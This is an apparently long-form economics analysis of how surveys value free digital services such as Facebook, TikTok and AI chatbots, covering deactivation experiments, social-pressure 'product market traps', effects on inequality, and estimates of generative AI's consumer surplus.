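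The 2025 paper doesn't report how much money participants would have accepted to stay off Facebook for longer, so the evidence for the 14% fall still comes from the 2018 experiment. To take part in 2020, people had to be willing to leave for $25 a week, or $100 for four weeks, which is almost the same cut-off as in 2018. So neither study shows what happens to the mood or valuations of people who would want more.

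### Large valuations and slightly better moods

Economists and commentators disagree about how to interpret these results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a commentary stressing how little the valuations changed. Even after a month away, most people wanted a substantial sum to stay off Facebook, so it still appears to generate a large consumer surplus. Those who had left were also more likely than the others to say that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had just tried living without it.

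Sunstein finds the same valuations puzzling. If mood were all that mattered, people who had a better month without Facebook should have been willing to stay off it for another month for nothing, yet they wanted $86. Besides the possibility that they anchored on their first answer, he suggests that they may not have noticed such a small improvement or connected it with leaving, or may not have wanted to be the only one missing from Facebook. They may also care about things that questions about mood don't capture, such as following politics or keeping up with friends, and accept a little more anxiety in return.

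That last explanation shows why neither measure can replace the other. Parents may be more anxious because they have children and still not want to give them up for any amount of money. But if people stay on Facebook out of habit, or because everyone else is there, the money value is a poor guide to how much better off Facebook makes them. The experiments don't distinguish these cases because they measured people's moods and the payment they required to leave, but not their reasons.

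The effects on mood are small, but they may be large compared with the effect of money. In the 2020 sample, people earning $50,000 to $100,000 reported an emotional state 0.16 standard deviations better than those earning less than $50,000, and leaving Facebook improved emotional state by more than a third of that gap. The comparison is rough, since people with higher incomes differ in many other ways. If it holds, reported moods would put Facebook's value well below zero, while similar users ask for about $100 a month to leave.

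Willingness to pay (WTP), the better measure for comparing a free service with lost wages, produces a third result. In Sunstein's survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but wanted $99 to stop. For eight other platforms, including YouTube and WhatsApp, the median WTP was between $5 and $10, and the median willingness to accept payment to stop (WTA) was between $88 and $100. In an earlier pilot, 46% of users said they would pay nothing. Sunstein thinks many of these answers were protests at being charged, but that other people may feel Facebook wastes their time and see no reason to pay for it.

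For a worker whose pay has fallen, the choice between these measures matters far more than the 14% difference. Valued at $99 a month, Facebook would make up for a pay cut of almost $1,200 a year, or about $1,000 if the valuation were 14% lower. Valued at $5 a month, it would make up for only $60 a year.

### What chatbot users might learn from a month off

Similar biases could affect valuations of AI chatbots, but Contractor and Reyes (2026) point out in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that most experiments that give people access to AI measure how well they do a task. Their own trial measured learning among 210 American undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay about it. The researchers let some students use AI and barred the rest from using it. Students with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test straight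 afterwards and kept their lead a week later. They also enjoyed the work 13% more.

These results measure what a student gains from AI in one session. To find out how much habit and mistaken forecasts inflate the value users place on a chatbot, researchers would have to pay regular users to go without one for several weeks and ask for their WTA before and after, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment.

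Chatbot users could misjudge the benefit even if they haven't formed a habit. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the developers were misjudging work they had just finished themselves. Someone who overestimates a chatbot's benefit in the same way will ask for too much money to give it up.

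Dependence could raise valuations too. Suppose a student needed three hours to write an essay before chatbots and needs one hour with a chatbot. After two years she is out of practice and would need four hours to write one alone. The chatbot originally saved her two hours per essay, but losing it now would add three hours. Her WTA reflects the three hours, so it would overstate what she has gained from AI by half. Contractor and Reyes found no such loss of skill after a single session, but they mention a study that found signs of it among doctors who perform endoscopies after they had used AI routinely.

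## TikTok and AI subscriptions for teenagers: products people buy because others have them

Part of the money people want for leaving Facebook may compensate them for being the only one of their friends to leave. If everyone left together, nobody would need that compensation, so it isn't value that Facebook creates. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) use "product market trap" to mean a product that many people use because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to value TikTok or Instagram, using questions that show how much of an app's apparent value comes from the fear of missing out.

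### Three prices for the same app

The students came from 365 universities and took part in the summer of 2023. Users of each app answered three questions about a four-week break from it.

The first question resembled the earlier Facebook experiments. Each user chose whether to keep the app or leave it for a sum of money while everyone else stayed on it. The researchers raised or lowered the sum after each answer until they knew the user's willingness to accept (WTA) to within $20. A computer would later draw a real offer for one student at each university, so it was in students' interest to answer honestly.

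For the second question, users imagined that the researchers had already offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to leave the platform, and that about 90% would do so. Users then said how much they would have to be paid to leave as well.

The third question was about the app's existence. One student, picked at random, would decide whether all participating students left the app together or nothing changed. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the student deciding didn't need to worry about harming them. Students who chose the shared break without being paid then said how much they would pay for it. People who didn't use the app also answered this question.

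| Average value of four weeks of the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, if everyone else stays on it | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, if most others at the university leave | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, compared with nobody at the university having it | −$24 | −$6 |
| To a non-user, compared with nobody at the university having it | −$65 | −$39 |

In answer to the third question, TikTok users would have paid $24 on average for everyone to be without it, and non-users would have paid even more. By this measure, the platform's value was negative for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. The first question alone would have suggested that TikTok gives each user $55 of surplus every four weeks and does no harm to non-users.

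### What the first price includes

Write u(1, X) for the wellbeing, in dollars, of someone who uses the app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for someone who doesn't. Set wellbeing at zero when nobody has the app. For a free app, the first question measures

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

and the third measures

total value = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

so that

individual surplus = total value − u(0, X)

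If non-users lose nothing when others use the app, u(0, X) is zero and the two measures are equal. For TikTok, the averages give $55 = −$24 − (−$79). The average user answered as if being the only one without TikTok would leave them $79 worse off over four weeks, and for Instagram the figure is $53. These losses are somewhat larger than the $65 and $39 that non-users would have paid to be rid of the apps, as we would expect if the people who most mind missing out are the ones who join.

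The answers to the second question show why a trap can be hard to escape. A student would pay $39 for TikTok if few classmates had it, but is $24 worse off when they all have it. So if the whole university agreed to quit, each student would be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few who know the latest trends.

Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they would rather nobody had. It came up in 76% of the answers about Instagram and 40% of those about TikTok. A third of the TikTok answers mentioned addiction, so habit also inflates the first price.

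### How firm are the negative values?

The negative averages are less certain than the gap between the first and third prices, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a break. Those who refused probably value the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. If the TikTok users who refused valued its existence at more than about $32 on average, the average user would gain from TikTok. For Instagram, the threshold is about $5.

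Non-users are also overrepresented, making up nearly half of the final TikTok sample but only a third of the students who started the survey. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) put the average value of TikTok at −$43, including non-users, in their policy brief *Product market traps in social media*. If non-users were weighted at a third, the average would be about −$38.

The researchers had promised to run a shared break only at universities where two thirds of students signed up. None reached that threshold, so no break took place. The company that recruited the students had registered, on average, only 7% of each university's undergraduates, yet students put the chance of reaching two thirds at about 45%. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception, but say they could find no other practical way to make the question feel real.

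The researchers also asked about map apps, which few people use for fear of missing out. Maps had a positive total value, and only 5% of students preferred a world without them, but their total value was still lower than their individual surplus. Some of that drop must come from something other than fear of missing out, such as a dislike of big technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. The same cause probably explains some of the drop for TikTok and Instagram. The drop was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps, and that difference is the best evidence of a trap.

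In response to a simpler question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Instagram is the worse trap by that measure, but TikTok is worse by the money valuations.

### The threatened TikTok ban of January 2025

The researchers could soon ask about a shared loss that might really happen, because an American law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its US business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27, conducted between 6 and 9 January. On average, respondents thought the ban had a 46% chance of taking effect, close to the 42% on the betting site Polymarket.

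Each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks in each of three situations: TikTok stays available, TikTok stays available but the researchers pay only this participant to leave it, and the government bans TikTok for everyone. The researchers could carry out the answers of one participant in ten.

| Average rise in the price of giving up the other app | If only this person leaves TikTok | If everyone loses TikTok |
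|---|---|---|
| Instagram | about $7 | $21 |
| YouTube | about $11 | $23 |
| Snapchat | about $0 | $8 |

If only one young person loses TikTok, they can watch videos elsewhere, but their friends are still on TikTok. If everyone loses it, the friends move too, and other apps become better replacements. This is especially true of Snapchat, which people mainly use to message each other. The payment a person would need to leave TikTok while others stay therefore overstates what users would lose if it closed for everyone.

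The researchers wanted to know which apps compete with TikTok, so they did not ask what people would pay for or against the ban. The higher prices for Instagram are ambiguous in the same way as the first price in the college study. Instagram may have become more enjoyable, or being off it may have become worse. In the second case, a ban on TikTok would move the trap to another app. Nobody could check the answers against a long ban, because TikTok shut down in the United States for only about 14 hours and President Trump then postponed enforcement.

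### A prize that two students can't both win

Most people use a chatbot alone, so someone who doesn't use one won't miss out on plans with friends. But a chatbot can still help one person get ahead of another. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how its owner compares with other people.

Suppose two equally good students write essays for a $100 prize. Without AI, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth $50 on average. An AI subscription costs $20. If only one student uses it, that student wins 90% of the time. If both use it, each has a 50% chance again.

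| Average winnings minus the cost of AI | Other student doesn't use AI | Other student uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use AI | $50 | $10 |
| Uses AI | $70 | $30 |

Each student is $20 better off using AI, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and both end up with $30 instead of $50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. An economist who measured each student's gain from the subscription, given that the other has one, would find a surplus of $20 each, or $40 in total. In fact, the two students are $40 worse off in total, which is the amount they paid the AI company. The earlier formula gives the same $20 surplus per student, since $20 = −$20 − (−$40).

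If the chatbot were free, the students would be exactly as well off as if it didn't exist. Each would still have to be paid $40 to give it up, because dropping it alone would cut their average winnings from $50 to $10. The measured surplus would therefore be $80, even though the students had gained nothing.

Most real uses combine a positional gain with an ordinary one. If the free chatbot also saved each student an hour of dull work worth $15, the true gain would be $15 and the measured gain $55. If students learned less because they used it, the true gain could be negative.

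### What parents bid for an AI subscription

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for this kind of contest among parents of teenagers. In two main experiments in spring 2025, about 2,000 parents bid for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's chatbot, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. As with the Dutch students' phone cameras, a randomly drawn sum decided whether a parent got the subscription or the money, so parents did best by bidding their true willingness to pay (WTP). The researchers carried out the result for one parent in a hundred.

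Each parent made four bids, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Only the bid for the case closest to the actual share counted. In the first experiment, bids rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage point increase in use by other teenagers. A straight line fitted to the bids rises from about $17 at 20% use to about $28 at 80%, an increase of more than 60%.

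People who see all four cases side by side may feel they should give different answers. The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), therefore includes a smaller experiment in which each of 186 parents saw only one case. The average bid was $17.98 at 20% and $26.02 at 80%. This $8 rise is smaller than the $11 rise in the main experiment but is unlikely to be due to chance.

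The researchers also tested whether warnings lower demand. All parents in the first experiment read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. A random half also read about a trial in which high school students who had used a chatbot later scored nearly 20% lower on a maths test taken without it. The warning made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but their bids were only $0.36 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the parents who read the warning, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

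Parents don't ignore risks when they buy. In the second experiment, where parents didn't read the sentence about better writing, the warning lowered bids by $4.22, almost a fifth. It also made bids rise about a third less with other teenagers' use. A stronger warning in a later experiment lowered bids too. Bids still rose with other teenagers' use in every version, with or without a warning, and this is the more robust result.

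### Fear of falling behind, or a better product?

A telephone is also worth more when other people have one, but hardly anyone would call telephones a trap. A product is a trap if people without it lose when others get it. Bursztyn and colleagues have several kinds of evidence that parents think their children would lose in this way if other children used AI and they didn't. In a follow-up survey of 200 parents, most agreed that a child who doesn't use AI is at a disadvantage, and most said they wouldn't let their child use it if no classmates did.

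Another possibility is that parents take other families' choices as a sign that AI is good. To test this, the researchers showed 674 American parents survey results in which either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who saw the higher figure rated Claude Pro only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale and were about as likely to want a ban. Both differences could be due to chance. The results don't rule out a modest effect, but they give little support to the idea that parents were judging AI's quality by how many others used it.

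Parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI also explained why they allowed it. The most common reason, given by only 20%, was keeping up with others. Other parents said that their child used AI only for hobbies, that they limited its use or that they couldn't control it. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the 20% as a minimum because short written answers are hard to classify.

The experiment asked parents whether they would prefer that no student used AI, but not how much they would pay for that, so it has no equivalent of the third question about TikTok. The results show that part of what parents bid depends on other families, but they don't show that AI leaves families worse off overall. The average bid was $28 when 80% of others used AI and about $11 lower when 20% did, and it might be lower still if nobody else used it. Even at 80%, the average bid was less than half the price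 of the subscription, so many of these parents wouldn't have bought it. Nearly all of their teenagers already used AI, mostly free versions, and the bids measure only what the paid version would add.

### Homework, job applications and recipes

How much this matters for AI as a whole depends on what people use it for. One subscriber told Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that she uses AI to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes, and once used it to diagnose a broken wine cooler. None of these uses is worth less because her neighbours can do the same. This is also true of translating a landlord's letter. For such uses, the amount a person would need to be paid to give up a chatbot while others keep theirs is a fair guide to its total value, apart from the problems of habit and hypothetical questions.

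Job applications are similar to the essay contest. A polished letter helps an applicant mainly by making her look better than the others, and that advantage disappears once they all have one. She still saves time, and AI may help her find a more suitable job. One parent who wanted to ban AI from schools let a daughter use it for résumés because she was looking for work. The researchers classified that answer as non-academic use rather than social pressure, although a job search is at least as competitive as homework.

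Schoolwork is partly positional. Grades that rank students are positional, but understanding fractions is useful however many classmates understand them. A tool's design affects this balance. In another experiment, 56% of parents favoured banning Photomath, an app that solves maths problems, but only 39% favoured banning Khanmigo, which works as a tutor. Parents' bids for the two tools rose by similar amounts as more teenagers used them, so parents felt similar pressure to buy a tool whether or not they approved of it.

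The positional share is probably higher among teenagers than among adults. American school principals surveyed by Campos and Singleton (2026) reported that students mainly use AI for homework help and writing. Adults use it for more varied purposes. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), 83% of surveyed users looked up information and 54% got help with writing. Writing help could mean a cover letter or a birthday message, so the categories don't show how much use is positional.

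The national estimates of AI's surplus come from asking people to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. The most recent, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates leave out effects on other people, which can also be good. For example, a woman who never uses a translation app gains when her new neighbours use one to talk to her. In the formula, u(0, X) is then positive, and individual surplus understates the total value.

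The results for TikTok and Instagram come from a group of students who are especially likely to feel left out. They were about 21 on average, mostly women, and estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students. Bursztyn and colleagues expect some effect among other people but don't claim that it would be as large. A retired Facebook user whose friends mostly stay in touch by phone may lose little by quitting while those friends stay on.

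The parents are also an unusual group. They had signed up for paid online surveys in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the main experiments excluded the half who failed a test of whether they understood the bidding. They answered in 2025, when schools had less experience with AI.

By contrast, Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 57.6% of parents of middle and high school students in a national American survey from August 2026 wanted all classes to include material on responsible AI use. Both results can be true, because a parent may wish that no student had AI and still want schools to teach its use now that nearly all students have it.

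## Ten digital services in thirteen countries: do poorer people gain more?

Free digital services might reduce inequality because rich and poor people get the same product. Brynjolfsson said in a 2025 talk that a billionaire's search engine is no better than anyone else's. Poorer people may also use free services more, since they have less money for other things and give up less pay for each hour they spend.

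The main evidence comes from *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed Facebook users in 13 countries. It concluded that people and countries with lower incomes obtain "relatively larger" gains from ten popular services. These gains are larger relative to income, as poorer users did not generally value the services at more dollars than richer users did.

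### Real offers to leave Facebook

In March and April 2022, 39,717 adults in the United States, Canada, Mexico, eight European countries, Japan and South Korea answered a survey that Facebook placed at the top of their feeds. Each person accepted or refused one offer of money to leave Facebook for a month, as in the earlier American experiment. The researchers drew the offer at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, converted into local currency. Each choice had a one in fifty chance of being carried out, though participants didn't know the odds.

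Of the people offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. The median willingness to accept (WTA) was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

Few people had to act on their answers. In a later version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues report that they selected 381 people to deactivate their accounts, of whom 170 tried and 113 succeeded and were paid. Deactivating took at least eight clicks, and the researchers notified people only by email, which some may never have seen. But if others changed their minds, they would have needed more money than they had agreed to accept, and the $31 median is too low.

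The researchers calculated yearly totals by multiplying each country's median by its number of active users and by 12. For Facebook, the total was $246 billion a year across the 13 countries, including $137 billion in the United States. One passage of the 2023 paper gives $284 billion, and NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* (2023) repeats that figure, but the later version of the paper uses $246 billion throughout. The correct calculation uses the average rather than the median, and the average is usually higher because some users name very large sums.

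### From one service to ten

The researchers could check who had left Facebook but not who had stopped using services such as Google Maps, so they valued the other nine services with a ranking task. Each participant saw three lists of three items and chose the best and worst item on each. The items were the ten services, not meeting friends in person, and sums of money from $5 to $500. People minded losing Google Search most, more than not seeing their friends. YouTube, Google Maps, WhatsApp, Amazon and Facebook also ranked high. TikTok, Instagram and Twitter ranked lower, and Snapchat came last.

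A statistical model gave each service a score based on these choices. The researchers set Facebook's score to 1 and used the scores to convert Facebook's value into values for the others:

value of a service = value of Facebook × score of the service relative to Facebook

The ten services together were valued at $2.52 trillion a year, or 5.95% of the 13 countries' combined GDP. The United States accounted for $1.29 trillion. The total is about ten times the value of Facebook alone, which implies roughly $320 a month, or $3,800 a year, for a user with the median valuation. That is about an eighth of the $32,252 a year total for eight categories of service in the 2017 American survey, which used hypothetical choices. However, that survey asked about whole categories, such as all search engines.

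The conversion assumes that a ranking shows how many times more money one service is worth than another, which isn't always true. If every user valued Google Search at $32 and Facebook at $31, they would all rank search first, and the model would give search an enormous score because of a one-dollar difference. Real tastes vary, so the actual scores are less extreme, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't check them against real offers for the other nine services.

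Any error in Facebook's value also affects the total for all ten services. If Facebook's median were $26 instead of $31, the total would be about $400 billion lower. If part of Facebook's value is compensation for missing out, as the TikTok and Instagram results suggest, the conversion includes that compensation in the value of Google Maps too.

Some respondents also ranked carelessly. Questions that offered two different sums of money included a check, and a third of the people who saw one of these questions failed it. The researchers dropped those 5,309 people but kept another 7,691 who never saw such a question. If the people in that second group were equally careless, about 2,500 of the 18,443 respondents whose rankings the researchers used are unreliable.

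### Richer countries gain more dollars and a similar or smaller share

Norwegians wanted about five times as much money as Romanians to give up Facebook for a month. Norway's GDP per person was also about five times Romania's, so Facebook was worth roughly 1% of GDP per person in both countries. Norwegians therefore gained far more in dollars, but about the same relative to income.

The 2023 paper finds that, across the 13 countries, the value of the ten services as a share of GDP per person was 2.09 percentage points lower for every extra $10,000 of GDP per person. This estimate weights countries by their number of Facebook users, so the United States counts far more than Ireland. When every country counts equally, the fall is 1.11 points, which is not quite statistically significant. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in each country's valuation, only about 17% of the simulations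 with equal weights showed a significant fall.

The later version compares dollar values instead. Users in a country with 1% higher GDP per person valued the services 0.68% more in dollars. Users in a country twice as rich therefore gain about 1.6 times as many dollars, which is about 80% as large a share of income. Without Mexico, the poorest of the 13, the 0.68% rises to 0.90%. Users in a country twice as rich then gain almost 1.9 times as many dollars, or about 93% as large a share of income.

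The researchers tested whether these figures differ from zero, but poorer countries gain a larger share of income only if the figures are below one. The reported p-values imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to just over 1 for all 13 countries, and from about 0.5 to 1.3 without Mexico. The data show quite clearly that people in richer countries gain more in dollars. The evidence that they gain less as a share of income is weaker and depends heavily on including Mexico.

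### A $20 gain and a $40 gain

Suppose a cleaner who earns $20,000 a year values a free service at $20 a month, and a lawyer who earns $100,000 values it at $40. The cleaner gains $240 a year, which is 1.2% of her income. The lawyer gains twice as much in dollars, $480, but that is only about 0.5% of her income.

If we add these sums to their incomes, the lawyer has 4.96 times as much as the cleaner instead of 5 times, so the service has reduced relative inequality. It has also increased absolute inequality, because the dollar gap between them grows from $80,000 to $80,240.

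To say who gained more, we need a distributional weight, the value given to an extra dollar for one person relative to another. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) uses a standard formula for this and applies it to income that includes consumer surplus:

social value = W^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

W is a person's income adjusted for surplus, and ε measures how much society dislikes inequality. At ε = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. As ε rises, a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer person. If the lawyer earns five times as much as the cleaner, a dollar for the cleaner counts about 5^ε times as much as a dollar for the lawyer.

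| Dislike of inequality (ε) | Weight on the cleaner's dollar | Cleaner's $20 counts as | Lawyer's $40 counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $20 | $40 |
| 0.43 | 2 | $40 | $40 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | $45 | $40 |
| close to 1 | close to 5 | close to $100 | $40 |

If a dollar matters more than twice as much to the cleaner, she gained more. Whether it does is a value judgement that no survey of what people would accept can settle.

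Reporting gains as a share of income already includes such a judgement, because dividing each gain by the person's income is equivalent to setting ε at 1. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do this for their conclusion about inequality, but their $2.52 trillion total adds up dollars, which is equivalent to setting ε at 0. Either is defensible, but applying a distributional weight to gains that are already shares of income counts the concern for the poor twice.

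Weights are also needed because a money valuation reflects both how much someone likes a service and how much she needs the money. The cleaner may settle for $20 because it pays for a week of bus fares. Similarly, *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) points out that willingness to pay (WTP) may be low because money is scarce rather than because the buyer cares little for the good. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) shows that the weight on people with high valuations should fall if those valuations come from high incomes, but need not fall if they come from strong tastes. If a rich and a poor user both ask for $31, the poor user probably benefits more from the service, because each dollar means more to her.

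### Rich and poor areas within a country

Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't know their participants' incomes, so they divided each country's users into three groups using an estimate of neighbourhood wealth, in squares about 2.4 kilometres wide. Facebook's median value was similar in the poorest and richest areas. Because people in poor areas earn less, the researchers concluded that Facebook is worth a larger share of their income.

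The wealth estimate is a crude measure for this purpose. It was built from satellite images, maps and phone data, and trained on household surveys from low- and middle-income countries, but most of the 13 countries are rich. Facebook also has to guess where people live, and even in the United States it places at most 68% of users in the right postal area. Wealthy and poor people can also live in the same square. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the wealth estimate would hide a relationship between wealth and valuations, so a poor measure would also produce their main finding that there is little relationship.

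Participants also reported their education, and the median value of Facebook was not statistically different between those with and without a college degree. Renters and homeowners gave similar values too. Women valued Facebook more than men did, and they have less wealth than men in all 13 countries.

These results make it likely that poorer users gain more as a share of their income, even though the wealth measure is weak. For the lawyer's gain to be as large a share of income as the cleaner's, she would have to value Facebook at five times as many dollars as the cleaner does, and a difference that large would probably have shown up in the data.

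The claim that the poor gain more in dollars has much less support. People in the poorest areas gave the highest values for some services, such as TikTok, while people in the richest areas gave the highest values for others, such as Google Search. For many services, people in both the poorest and richest areas gave higher values than those in the middle group. Most of the differences could be due to chance.

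More use by poorer people wouldn't necessarily raise their gains much. The third of participants who used Facebook most spent nearly 13 times as long on it as the third who used it least, but the median value they placed on it was only about twice as high, at $40.61 a month compared with $19.72.

### A British test with reported incomes

Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, ran a useful check without Meta's involvement. In 2020 and 2021, they asked British adults how much money they would accept to give up each of 30 products. The two largest surveys had 10,000 participants each. The questions were hypothetical, but the researchers could identify people with incomes below £20,000.

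The effect of low income is reported for six products: Facebook, Twitter, Snapchat, online search, online news and public parks. After accounting for age, sex, education and region, people on low incomes did not value any of them significantly differently from other people. This agrees with the finding that dollar values vary little with income within a country. However, adjusting for education removes part of the difference between rich and poor.

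People with degrees valued a year of Facebook £677 less than similar people with no qualifications did, but valued online search £693 more. LinkedIn and Wikipedia were worth about twice as much to Londoners as to the average respondent. Who appears to gain therefore depends partly on which services a study includes. If the thirteen-country study had included LinkedIn and Wikipedia instead of TikTok and Snapchat, it would probably have shown larger gains for the better off. Coyle and Nguyen warn against calculating a national total without accounting for such differences.

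An American study supports the size of the Facebook estimate but raises doubts about the conversion to other services. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) directly asked users of four platforms how much money they would need to leave for a month. The averages were $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X (formerly Twitter). Instagram and X came fairly close to Facebook, although both ranked below it in the thirteen-country survey. The results can be partly reconciled because Aral and colleagues surveyed each platform's own users, while the ranking included Facebook users who had never opened Twitter. Collis worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

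### People outside the survey

Active Facebook users made up 59.4% of the population on average in the 13 countries. The researchers weighted their sample by age, sex, type of phone and activity on Facebook, but not by income, to match Facebook's users. They say these users may not represent people who use no digital goods.

People who don't use free digital services gain nothing directly from them. Coyle and Nguyen note that 6% of people in Britain had no internet at home in December 2021, and that the over-75s were the largest group among them. If 70% of poor people and 90% of rich people use a service, and every user values it at $31 a month, the average gain is $21.70 for the poor group and $27.90 for the rich. At the incomes of the cleaner and the lawyer, the gain is still a larger share of income for the poor group (1.3% compared with 0.3%). So leaving out non-users is unlikely to reverse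 the result for the average poor person, but it hides the poor people who get nothing. Even among its users, Facebook can be worth less than $5 to one person and more than $100 to another.

Getting online also costs money, which the researchers treat as negligible because most people already have a phone with an internet plan. Someone who leaves Facebook for a month will usually keep her phone and plan, so her survey answer doesn't subtract their cost. But a $30 monthly plan costs 1.8% of the cleaner's income and less than 0.4% of the lawyer's. If the cleaner pays for the plan mainly to use free services, her net gain is smaller than the survey suggests.

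Poorer people can gain more from a free service when they don't already own an alternative. If Google Maps disappeared, the lawyer could use the navigation system built into her car, while the cleaner would have to buy one or do without. The cleaner might therefore ask for more money than the lawyer to give up the free map. But if both had to buy the same replacement for $15 a month, neither would need more than $15 a month in compensation, which would cover it. Without compensation, the cleaner would still suffer more, and only a distributional weight would reflect that.

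### Authors from Meta

Five of the eight authors worked at Meta during the research, and four still did when the paper appeared. Meta employees led the project inside the company, designed the survey and analysed the data. Brynjolfsson and Collis had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. The authors disclose all of this.

The researchers compare Facebook's $246 billion value to users in the 13 countries with Meta's worldwide advertising revenue of $115 billion, and conclude that consumers receive most of the gains. That conclusion is convenient for Meta, but there is no sign that they inflated Facebook's value. Their $31 median is lower than the $42 from the American experiment of 2016 and 2017, and far below the $100 that Allcott and colleagues found in 2018. The bigger problem is that outside researchers can't repeat the survey without Meta's help, because only Meta can draw a random sample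 of Facebook's users.

The later version also addresses the objection that habit inflates the valuations. Two years after the experiment, people who had deactivated their accounts were about as likely as other participants to be using Facebook (a difference of 0.2 percentage points). But only 113 people had deactivated, so one person changes their rate by almost a percentage point. Those who returned to Facebook may also have done so out of habit.

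### From valuations to living standards

The survey took place once, so it compares people's lives in 2022 with an imaginary 2022 in which they had the same incomes but not these services. It can't show that inequality in living standards has fallen over time. Some free services also replaced other free things, such as broadcast television, which rich and poor people already shared.

The effect is smaller if the services are worth less. If the ten services are worth $3,800 a year to both the cleaner and the lawyer, the lawyer's total falls from 5 times the cleaner's to about 4.4 times. If each service is worth only $5 a month, the lowest median WTP in Sunstein's survey, the ten are worth $600 a year and the ratio falls to 4.9. WTP is the better measure for comparing free services with pay, so the smaller change may be more accurate.

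Digital technology also affects the things people pay for. Arvai and Mann (2023), in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age*, measured how much digital equipment and software American industries used to make more than 300 products, then matched these products to household spending. This digital capital made up about 15% of the capital used to produce what the poorest 30% of households bought between 2010 and 2017, compared with about 17% for everyone else. Richer households spend more on finance, insurance and education, which use more digital capital than food and clothing do.

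Prices rose more slowly for the more digital products, so inflation was lower for richer households. Between 1997 and 2017, only the top fifth of households gained enough income to cover the higher cost of what they had bought in 1997. Using a model, Arvai and Mann estimate that digitalisation raised the consumption of rich households by almost 30% over 60 years and left poor households hardly better off. Price changes account for about a quarter of the effect. In a March 2026 version, they again find that price changes reduced the gains of poorer households and increased those of richer ones.

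Their result is open to question because the gap of two percentage points in digital content is small, and food differs from insurance in many other ways that affect prices. Both findings can still be true, because their work covers goods with prices, while the ten services are mostly free. Free services can narrow the relative gap between rich and poor while digital technology as a whole widens it.

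In the presentation that includes his $97 billion estimate for generative AI, Collis repeats the conclusion that digital goods reduce inequality. One premise of that conclusion, that rich and poor people get the same product, is weaker for chatbots. A billionaire and a cleaner may get the same Google search, but people who pay for a chatbot can usually get a more capable model, or more use of it, than those on the free version.

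## The estimates for generative AI, from $97 billion to $183 billion

The widely quoted figures for what Americans gain from chatbots all come from one team and one survey question. In an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that users gained $97 billion in 2024, or about 0.33% of GDP. With Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen, they have since estimated the annual gain at $116 billion for July 2025, $172 billion for March 2026 and $183 billion for July 2026.

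### One question and one multiplication

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the March 2026 survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer researchers' questions. They screened out anyone who had never used generative AI and kept 1,908 answers. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would accept it to give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning.

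As with Facebook, the team fitted a logit curve to the answers to find the median willingness to accept (WTA). The mean is the area under the demand curve, which the team calculated by adding up the share of users who would refuse each sum, from nothing to $500. The national total is

consumer surplus = mean WTA × number of users × 12

For March 2026 this gives

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

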